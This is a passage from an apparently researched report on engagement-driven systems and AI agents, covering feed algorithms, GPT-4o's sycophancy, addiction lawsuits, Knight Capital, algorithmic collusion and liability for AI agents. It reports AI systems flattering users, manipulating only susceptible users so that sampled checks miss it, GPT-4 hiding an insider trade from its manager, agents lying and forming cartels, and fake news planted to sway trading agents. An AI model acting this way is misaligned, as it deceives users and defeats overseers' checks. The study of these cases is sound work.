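Turning off a feed's algorithm may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues moved X users between chronological and ranked feeds for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several issues, but those who switched to the chronological feed did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Neither switch had a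 significant effect on hostility between the parties. Most Facebook users in 2020 had used a ranked feed for years, so removing it for three months may not have revealed the influence it had already had.

### Chatbots trained on approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had begun to flatter users. Users posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

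OpenAI gave its account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The arithmetic is similar to that of a news feed. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.) If approval counts half as much as quality, the candid answer scores higher overall, 1.10 to 0.95. If approval counts twice as much as quality, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0.

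OpenAI had some warning, as some expert testers thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, people who tried the update seemed to like it, and its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of these encouraging results, and later described this as the wrong call. According to a *New York Times* investigation that November, users in OpenAI's trials had also been more likely to come back to this version every day.

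This falls somewhere between a harm the firm did not foresee and one it accepted. Staff had noticed the behaviour, but OpenAI seems not to have grasped how bad it was until the public used the model. It then acted within days, whereas Facebook took years, probably partly because ChatGPT users could see the flattery and post screenshots of it. Facebook users see only their own feeds and cannot tell which posts the ranking pushed down.

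The commercial temptation remained after OpenAI withdrew the update. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the older model's warmth that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. That month, OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent but did pay attention to whether people returned. People can return because a chatbot is useful or because it is agreeable, and the return rate alone doesn't show which.

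GPT-4o's flattery was general enough for outsiders to notice, but models can also learn to target only some users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who responded well to it, even when only 2% were susceptible. They learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem. Safety training helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

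In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained models to win simulated elections, in addition to the sales and social media tasks described earlier. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, so the reward for pleasing an audience partly overrode those instructions.

Percentages like these can make small changes sound large. The social media figure, 188.6% more disinformation alongside 7.5% more engagement, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation increased by about three posts in a hundred. Populist rhetoric is also a matter of political taste and need not be deceptive. The audiences were language models, which may reward different things from real voters. Still, three more false posts in a hundred would be serious on a platform that publishes millions a day, and a firm that looked only at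 engagement would see an improvement.

### Verdicts and settlements over addictive design

American courts have begun to decide who pays when a product built for engagement harms its users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child and that this worsened her mental health. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July.

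A company can be negligent even if it did not foresee a harm, as long as a careful company would have. But California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury evidently thought the companies had done something worse than overlook a risk. The jury considered one woman's experience, so its verdict does not measure how social media affects teenagers in general.

The appeals will probably depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The woman's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Ranking is harder to classify because the company designs it, but it selects other people's posts. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 covers it. The Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook*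 (2019) that the law covered recommendations, while the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that it did not protect TikTok's. In August 2026 another federal appeals court allowed a large group of addiction lawsuits to proceed (CBS News, *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*).

Individuals, school districts and local governments have thousands of cases pending, but few have reached a jury. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. Meta then settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial. Snap did the same in early November, during jury selection (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm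 Trial*).

New Mexico has sued Meta on its own. In a child safety case, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in March 2026, and a judge added $567 million in August. In October another judge, Francis Mathew, ordered it to pay $25 billion in a separate case. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) describes that case as mainly about privacy, so it is not a ruling on feeds. Jurors in that case rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content.

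According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Judge Mathew found that Facebook continued to make promises about privacy after its employees warned that it could not keep them. Meta says it will appeal and argues that the state never proved that the statements harmed anyone.

The agreement most likely to change Meta's product is its August 2026 settlement with nearly every state, reached eight days after a trial began in Oakland, California. The states had accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied this and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish what the company knew. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. A federal judge approved the deal on the day it was announced (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Some reports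 give $18 billion because Meta made a separate agreement with Texas (AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

Spread over ten years, the full sum comes to less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue, which exceeded $200 billion last year. The changes to the product may matter more. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these among others for users under 18:

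- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no display of how many likes a post has received
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

A time limit restrains any system that pursues engagement, however it ranks posts, because the system cannot gain a third hour of a teenager's time. The limit depends on Meta knowing who is under 18, and the settlement gives the company a year to meet targets for estimating age accurately. The option of a chronological feed is weaker because it affects only the teenagers who choose it. In the 2020 experiment, people given a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, so making that feed the default would probably have cost Meta a good deal.

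An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to the states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes some limits. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers are unlikely to see the data. The settlement also does not restrict infinite scroll.

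About $5 billion of the total is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour, and the night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am. The condition reduces the risk that a company that restricts teenagers on its own will send them to a competitor. It also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals.

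## Automated trading: Knight Capital and learning agents

Trading firms let software act without approval earlier than most businesses did, because a market opportunity may last less than a second. A malfunction can lose the software's owner a fortune within an hour, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012. The rules on automated trading deal mainly with such malfunctions. They contain much less about software that works well and learns to share profits with its rivals at other investors' expense.

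### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was a broker in New Jersey that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The software at fault was a router that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

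Until 2003 the router used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was filled. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was filled, and did not retest it.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

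From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system was live. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

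In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise and some got better ones.

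The router followed fixed rules, like MCAS at Boeing, and had no profit goal. Its speed amplified a technician's mistake. Knight bore most of the cost, so it had a strong reason to prevent the accident. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on data left over from a weekend test. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

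### The market access rule

Knight had broken a rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 and that had applied since July 2011. The market access rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. Such a broker must have controls that do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
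- reject orders of an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates
- block orders that fail any legal requirement that applies before an order is placed
- send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade

The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control". It must also review all the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

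Exclusive control matters because many investors trade through a broker's connection. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that only the broker may adjust a customer's limit during the day. A hedge fund whose program is losing money therefore cannot raise its own limit. Brokers may use another company's software for these controls, but they must examine it themselves and may not rely only on the supplier's description. The rule covers securities but not futures.

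Knight had many of the right controls but had not connected them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing linked that limit to the router. The router kept sending orders while the unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen. It did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

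The annual certificate did not help either. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the rule required a statement that its controls did comply. Correcting this drafting error would have changed nothing, because the chief executive believed the controls were adequate. The review behind the certificate mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router itself failed. Wells Fargo's auditors made a similar mistake when they rated controls "Effective" because the bank was catching offenders.

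The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, in its first action under the rule, and required it to hire an independent consultant. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so it probably gave Knight little extra reason to be careful, but the published order showed other brokers in detail which connections to check.

European rules are similar. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the European Union's main standard, RTS 6, which requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, apply controls before each trade, monitor trading in real time and keep records. The American rule does not mention testing, the step Knight skipped in 2005.

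### Why informed traders gain by holding back

A malfunctioning router is easy to recognise as a failure because it harms its owner. It is harder to recognise when traders have learned to coordinate, because they do so by trading less. A model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985 shows why. Informed traders know what a share is really worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sets the price but sees only the total of all orders, so can't tell which come from informed traders. The more the informed traders buy, the higher the price rises, and the less each of them earns per share.

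Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a simple version of this market with two informed traders. Suppose everyone else expects a share to be worth $100, and the two traders know that it is worth $110. Their version implies these averages, with profit under competition set at 100:

| Situation | Average price | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $106.67 | 100 |
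| Both hold back | $105.00 | 112.5 |
| One holds back, the other does not | $106.25 | 84 for the first, 127 for the second |

When two traders hold back, each places orders a quarter smaller than under competition. They earn more, and the price moves only halfway to the true value instead of two thirds of the way. Each would earn still more by trading heavily while the other held back, but the threat of retaliation can deter this, just as it can deter petrol stations that keep prices high from undercutting each other.

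### Learned punishment and "artificial stupidity"

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether learning programs would discover this without communicating. They added two features to Kyle's market. Some investors ignore news about the share and trade against the current price, buying when it seems low compared with the long-term average. The market maker also dislikes holding a large stock of shares, so its prices reflect information imperfectly.

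The informed traders are Q-learning programs, like those of Calvano and colleagues, but they score orders instead of prices. Each program sees the current value of the asset and the previous period's value and price. After each period it updates the score of the order it placed:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation).

Here α is the forgetting rate, which is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profit.

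The programs earned more than competition would allow across a wide range of markets, in two ways. When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the programs learn to punish, although none of them has a concept of punishment. At first they trade at random, and aggressive orders score well. Once all of them trade aggressively, the price follows the value closely and those scores fall. By experimenting occasionally, the programs find that cautious orders earn more, but only after the price has moved moderately. After a sharp move, aggressive trading is still the best choice. The programs therefore settle on trading cautiously until the price moves sharply, then trading aggressively for a while. If one program trades aggressively while the others are cautious, it moves the price and triggers aggressive trading that cuts its own profit.

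This depends on a price that reveals what the others did. In a noisy market the price does not reveal this, and the programs hold back because of a flaw in how they learn, which lets bad luck but not good luck have a lasting effect. Suppose that an aggressive order gains 40 or loses 20 with equal probability, an average of 10, while a cautious order always earns 8. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores future profit for simplicity.) A program with α = 0.2 starts with the correct score of 10 for the aggressive order. A loss lowers the score to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. The program switches to the cautious order and, once it has stopped experimenting, never places the aggressive orders that would correct the score. A gain raises the score to 16, so the program keeps placing the aggressive order, and later results correct the score.

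A single trader with this bias would lose by it. When all the informed traders have it, they all trade cautiously and share higher profits. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative and the market less liquid, meaning that orders move the price more. They respond differently to changes in the market, and in a draft from March 2025 Dou and colleagues also found that they have different victims:

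| | Learned punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | More shared profit | Less shared profit |
| More weight on future profit | More shared profit | Little change |
| Fewer informed traders | More shared profit | More shared profit |
| Main losers | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection is reasonable for the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues concede might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition, because that definition requires punishment. But other investors still trade at less accurate prices, whatever the behavior is called.

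A more serious objection is that the bias might not survive outside a simulation. All the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, and a firm with a better algorithm could profit from its rivals' excessive caution. Dou and colleagues reply in the draft that no firm would want to upgrade first, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. That requires trading firms to hold back from buying better technology, which seems unlikely given how much an early lead can earn. Learned punishment is more robust to this problem because a trader that stops cooperating loses by it.

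### Planning agents that create bubbles

Q-learning programs react to the latest situation. A program that can plan may act now to change the situation it will face later. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) simulates planning programs in a market where some investors follow trends, buying when prices rise and selling when they fall.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and several informed traders buy it together until the price reaches $105. Trend followers see the rise and push the price to $115. The informed traders then sell at an average of $110, and the price collapses. This scheme is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the bubble is large, each informed trader wants to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a trader who dropped out.

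Without communicating, the simulated planners overcame both problems by using rules that change their behaviour when the price crosses certain levels. When trend following was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles. Goldstein (2026), presenting this work at a European Central Bank forum, said that this behaviour exposes markets to greater fragility and price volatility. He added that early theoretical work suggests human traders may still have an advantage over AI in many cases.

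A program can also learn to manipulate a price without partners. In some theoretical markets, prices respond to orders in a way that lets a trader profit just by buying and selling in the right pattern. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) compared two ways of finding that pattern. The first estimated from past trades how prices respond, then calculated the most profitable manipulation. The second trained a reinforcement learning program directly on a sample of the same size. The trained program did better when the estimates were imprecise, as they usually are in practice. The researchers chose a market with a known weakness, so the result does not show how often real markets have one. But it suggests that a firm could train a manipulative trading program without anyone there understanding how the manipulation works.

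### Does anyone punish a trader who breaks ranks?

Tran and Yu devised a direct test of whether agents punish one another. They copy a running market, including every agent's memory and all future random events. In the copy, they force one agent to deviate for a single period, for example by cutting its price from 1.81 to 1.63. Apart from some randomness in how the models run, any difference in how its rival then behaves must come from the cut. The rival is enforcing high prices if it responds more strongly than a seller who cares only about current profit would, and if that response makes the cut lose money.

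They used the test to study what reinforcement learning teaches small LLMs in the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues. The reward was always the agent's own profit. Only the opponent in training changed, and it made a large difference:

| Opponent in training | What the agent learned | Two copies of the agent together |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup, whatever the rival does | Close to competitive prices |
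| A rival that copies its last price | To keep its price high and ignore cuts | About 1.5 times the competitive profit, but a 10% cut pays |
| A rival that often undercuts | To match cuts | At best about the same profit, and a 10% cut loses money in four of nine runs |

The second and third kinds of agent can charge the same prices and earn the same profits, so an investigator who looked only at the market could not tell them apart. But a single defector could break up a market of the second kind, while agents of the third kind can make defection unprofitable. They learned to do this only by adapting to a rival that defected, and their enforcement was fragile because price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

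No LLM learned by itself to start a price war against the cheating rival, although a war would have deterred the rival and been profitable. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already tries, and the agents tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu forced a war in one opportunity out of ten, the agents learned to start wars, but in three of four runs they mostly did so only in situations like those in training.

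The results for trading differ from those for pricing. Q-learning programs in Kyle's market captured much of the possible gain from holding back, but when one was forced to deviate, its rivals did not react and the deviation was profitable. With very little noise, rivals did react, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. These results support the learning bias that Dou and colleagues describe more than the learned punishment they also describe. They do not refute learned punishment, because Dou and colleagues found that it requires investors who ignore news, and the market Tran and Yu describe has none.

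Some LLM traders looked collusive for a trivial reason. After training against copies of themselves, two agents simply ordered the number of shares equal to the value in their prompt. In a market with twice the usual noise they earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, slightly more than a perfect cartel would expect. They placed the same orders when they traded alone. On Tran and Yu's index, where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, two traders who follow this rule score

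4 × (1 − √2/s),

where s is the amount of noise trading relative to the variation in the share's value. That gives −1.7 when s is 1, 1.2 when it is 2 and 2.6 when it is 4. One fixed habit can therefore look like fierce competition in one market and like extreme collusion in another.

Among the LLMs that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts without being instructed to. Given Fish and colleagues' instructions, it matched a forced 10% cut in full, a much stronger reaction than Fish and colleagues had measured in GPT-4. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the trained models had only 0.6 billion parameters, and there were only nine runs, so the exact counts are weak evidence. The dependence on the training opponent is the more useful finding, because a firm that trains a pricing or trading agent chooses the agent's training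 opponents, perhaps without realising that this choice affects whether the agent will support a cartel.

### What order limits can and cannot stop

A working order limit would have stopped Knight's router within seconds or minutes, whatever the cause of the fault. It would do the same to an LLM agent that started sending absurd orders, and nobody would need to understand the agent's reasoning. This is an advantage because a broker can test a limit much more easily than it can test a model.

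Traders that hold back would not trigger the same limit. Their orders are smaller than those of honest competitors, they make money, and no order duplicates another. A chief executive could truthfully certify that every control complied with the market access rule. The rule requires controls for legal compliance as well as for losses, but a computer checking one order at a time cannot detect a pattern that exists only across several firms. Position limits might restrict planners that create bubbles, since those traders must build up large holdings. But a broker sets its limits to protect its own finances, so they could still allow a sizeable bubble.

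As with pricing software, a firm has little reason to look for coordination that raises its own profits. The exception is coordination caused by a learning bias, which the firm could benefit from correcting. Tran and Yu's test would help a regulator more than a firm's own risk department. It requires a copy of the agent and a simulated market, so the regulator would need the power to demand both.

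### Language models that trade real money

Ren and colleagues, who survey research on LLM trading agents, report that some now trade with real money, including in public contests. Much of the evidence on their performance comes from backtests, which run an agent on past prices that its model may have memorized. In one study the survey covers, the agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of the models' training data. LLM traders also read the news, which gives outsiders a way to influence them. In another study, 69% of the fake news items researchers planted reached the agent's decision, and about 27% changed the trade.

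Supervisors are used to software that follows written logic, produces records that staff reconcile daily, and behaves the same way given the same inputs. According to Ren and colleagues, LLM agents break all three assumptions. An agent may store a false headline in its memory and act on it days later. The usual records show what the agent ordered but not why, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

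An early experiment showed how misleading such an explanation can be. In 2023 the safety lab Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a firm under pressure to perform. The model received an inside tip about a merger and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade in its report to its manager, without being told to lie. GPT-4 is now obsolete, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models would do this, but GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers in the vending machine tests of 2026. A compliance officer who read only the report to the manager would have missed the offence, and would have needed a record of the messages the model had received to find it.

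Regulators have responded unevenly. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk. According to Ren and colleagues, the new guidance describes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, and excludes both. The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, has gone further. Its briefing on algorithmic trading holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others and extends its expectations on governance and explainability to AI. The American market access rule covers all orders, so a broker must still apply it to orders from an LLM agent, but the broker has less guidance on how to check the agent itself.

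Neither approach deals with coordination, and Goldstein warned the European Central Bank's forum that methods for detecting human collusion might not suit AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that the difficulty goes deeper, because AI agents can learn how people think while people may be unable, even in principle, to understand how the agents decide. He recommends separating markets so that part of the system could still run on human traders.

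The experiments do not support the phrase "even in principle." Dou and colleagues could explain both ways their programs came to share profits, and Tran and Yu could tell punishment from habit without reading their agents' reasoning. They could do so because they had the programs and could rerun the market, advantages that supervisors of real trading usually lack.

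## Liability: who answers when an AI agent breaks the law

Supervisors who cannot look inside an AI agent will often learn of a breach only after it has harmed someone. When a human employee breaks the law at work, rules that courts mostly settled long ago usually require the employer to compensate the victims, and a court can punish the employee as well. Software has no money to lose and cannot go to prison, so a firm that replaces an employee with an AI agent removes the threat of individual punishment.

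### How a firm answers for its staff

A principal can be vicariously liable without being at fault. If a delivery driver knocks down a cyclist on the way to a customer, the employer owes compensation even if it chose the driver carefully and told them to slow down. The employer profits from the deliveries and can usually afford to pay.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, separately makes an employer or other principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent".

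Corporate criminal liability goes further and treats the company itself as an offender. The US Supreme Court accepted this in a 1909 case against the New York Central railroad, largely for reasons of public policy. Under federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A company has no mind, so the court treats the employee's knowledge and intention as the company's. Prosecutors could therefore charge Boeing with fraud over what two of its employees had told the regulator.

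Both doctrines start from a person who did something wrong. The Restatement says that a computer program cannot currently be a legal agent and is only an instrument of whoever uses it. When an AI agent does something that would be fraud if a person did it, there may be no employee whose intention a court could attribute to the company.

### When a fine is a cost of business

A firm that cares only about money will break the law whenever it expects to gain by it. A penalty deters such a firm only if

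p × F > G,

where p is the chance of detection and punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose illegal pricing earns a firm $10 million, the fine is $30 million, and the chance of having to pay it is 20%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The expected penalty is $6 million, so the firm comes out $4 million ahead on average, even though the fine is three times the gain. To deter the firm, the fine must exceed G/p:

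| Chance of punishment | Fine needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than $20 million |
| 20% | More than $50 million |
| 5% | More than $200 million |
| 1% | More than $1 billion |

If the firm must also repay the gain when caught, each figure falls by $10 million. The larger fines may still be useless, because a company worth $40 million can lose no more from a fine of $1 billion than from one of $40 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

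The threat of prison helps fill this gap. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, pointed out that managers must serve their own prison sentences, while shareholders pay a company's fine. Most people would refuse to carry out the illegal pricing for a $50,000 bonus if it came with a 20% chance of prison, so the company may obey the law because it cannot find anyone willing to break it.

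### What a penalty does to software

An AI agent makes no such calculation for itself. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the main study of AI agents through the law of agency, argues that rewards and penalties work on human self-interest, which software lacks unless someone builds it in. The firm pays the fine, and the agent's conduct changes only if the firm retrains it or changes its instructions.

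An agent that does take its owner's fines into account may be no safer. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal but not to the law, and such an agent would go ahead with the illegal pricing.

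One could give the agent assets of its own to lose. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that the agent would then start protecting its own money, creating the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might likewise resist being switched off.

The chance of detection may also rise or fall. Suppose an agent commits 1,000 small frauds worth $100 each, and each has a 1% chance of being detected. If investigators treat every fraud separately, the fine for each must exceed $10,000 to deter it. But if finding one leads them to a log of all the others, the chance that they find everything is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A total fine slightly above the total gain of $100,000 would then be enough.

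This assumes that the frauds come to light independently. If the same gap in oversight hides them all, the chance of detection stays near 1%. Glad is optimistic and expects software to leave more evidence than conspirators who kept notes on paper did. He is probably right where the logs survive, but firms decide what their agents record and how long the records are kept. A legal duty to keep those records might deter more crime than a larger fine.

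### Looking for intent

Many offences require knowledge or intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that these concepts do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. Glad looks for intent in people, since in his view it "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". That covers a manager who knowingly uses an agent to do what the manager could not lawfully do, but not one who had no idea what the agent was doing.

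In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two agents based on Google's Gemini decide how much of two products to make. No prompt mentioned coordination. With a prompt about efficient production, the agents divided the market completely within two rounds, with each making one product. With a prompt about dominating the competitor, they took five rounds to specialise partly. The experiment was tiny, and specialising can be efficient without collusion, so it is weak evidence about markets. But a manager who asks for efficiency has hardly shown criminal intent, and the vending machine agents that formed explicit cartels had also been told only to make money.

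The alternative is to look for intent in the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several methods:

- A court could presume that an agent knows whatever was in its input, as courts presume that a company knows the contents of its own records.
- It could read the agent's written reasoning. Claude Fable 5's remark about "plausible deniability" would be damaging evidence against a human manager. Clean reasoning proves less, since it can be misleading.
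- It could use tools that interpret a model's internal activity, if they become reliable enough.
- It could weigh all of this together with the agent's instructions and the conduct its owner tolerated, as some scholars propose for companies.

Another proposal is to drop the mental element of the offence. An agent would then commit an offence if it made a false statement to obtain property and a reasonable person with the same information would have foreseen the harm. Courts would not have to decide whether an AI agent can have a mental state, which they are unlikely to settle soon. This test would be a fair basis for fines and compensation, but a poor basis for imprisoning a manager who knew nothing about the offence.

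### Courts reject the chatbot defence

The best-known decision on liability for an AI system's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week and got no refund.

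Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that argument remarkable. He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in total with interest and fees.

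Rivers held that Air Canada itself had been negligent, and did not rely on vicarious liability. The airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked or what care it had taken, so he in effect inferred carelessness from the wrong answer, which brings the decision close to liability without fault. The law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level, with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued its case badly and did not even produce the contract it relied on.

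Later decisions have gone the same way. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves and regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that insurers are also leaving businesses to pay for information their chatbots make up.

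Each of these rulings concerned words that a company had published to its customers or users, so the words were easy to attribute to the company. The rulings leave open harder questions about what an owner knew and could have prevented when its agent deceives a supplier or fixes prices by email.

### Agency law as a guide

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems. Like an employee, an AI agent may have information its principal lacks, exceed its authority, or serve someone else's interests. Some AI agents can also create subagents at will, whereas a human agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint one, except in emergencies. Kolt would require agents to carry identifiers and keep logs, and would hold their makers and users liable. He also wants agents to take account of harm to people other than their users.

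He doubts that the old rules can simply be applied to software. Principals are liable only for harms they could foresee, but AI agents often do things nobody foresaw. Specialists must meet a higher standard of care than generalists, which might discourage a large developer from building a specialised medical or legal agent and leave the work to a less careful company. Oliver raises a more basic difficulty. A principal is less likely to be liable for an agent it does not control, so a firm could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less.

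*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also rejects applying agency law directly and instead treats it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that the whole debate relies on the common law of countries such as Britain and America and leaves out civil law and other traditions.

Oliver's difficulty has a fairly simple solution. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a person. A court that followed this rule would treat failing to supervise the agent as a breach of duty rather than an excuse.

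### Agents that refuse illegal orders

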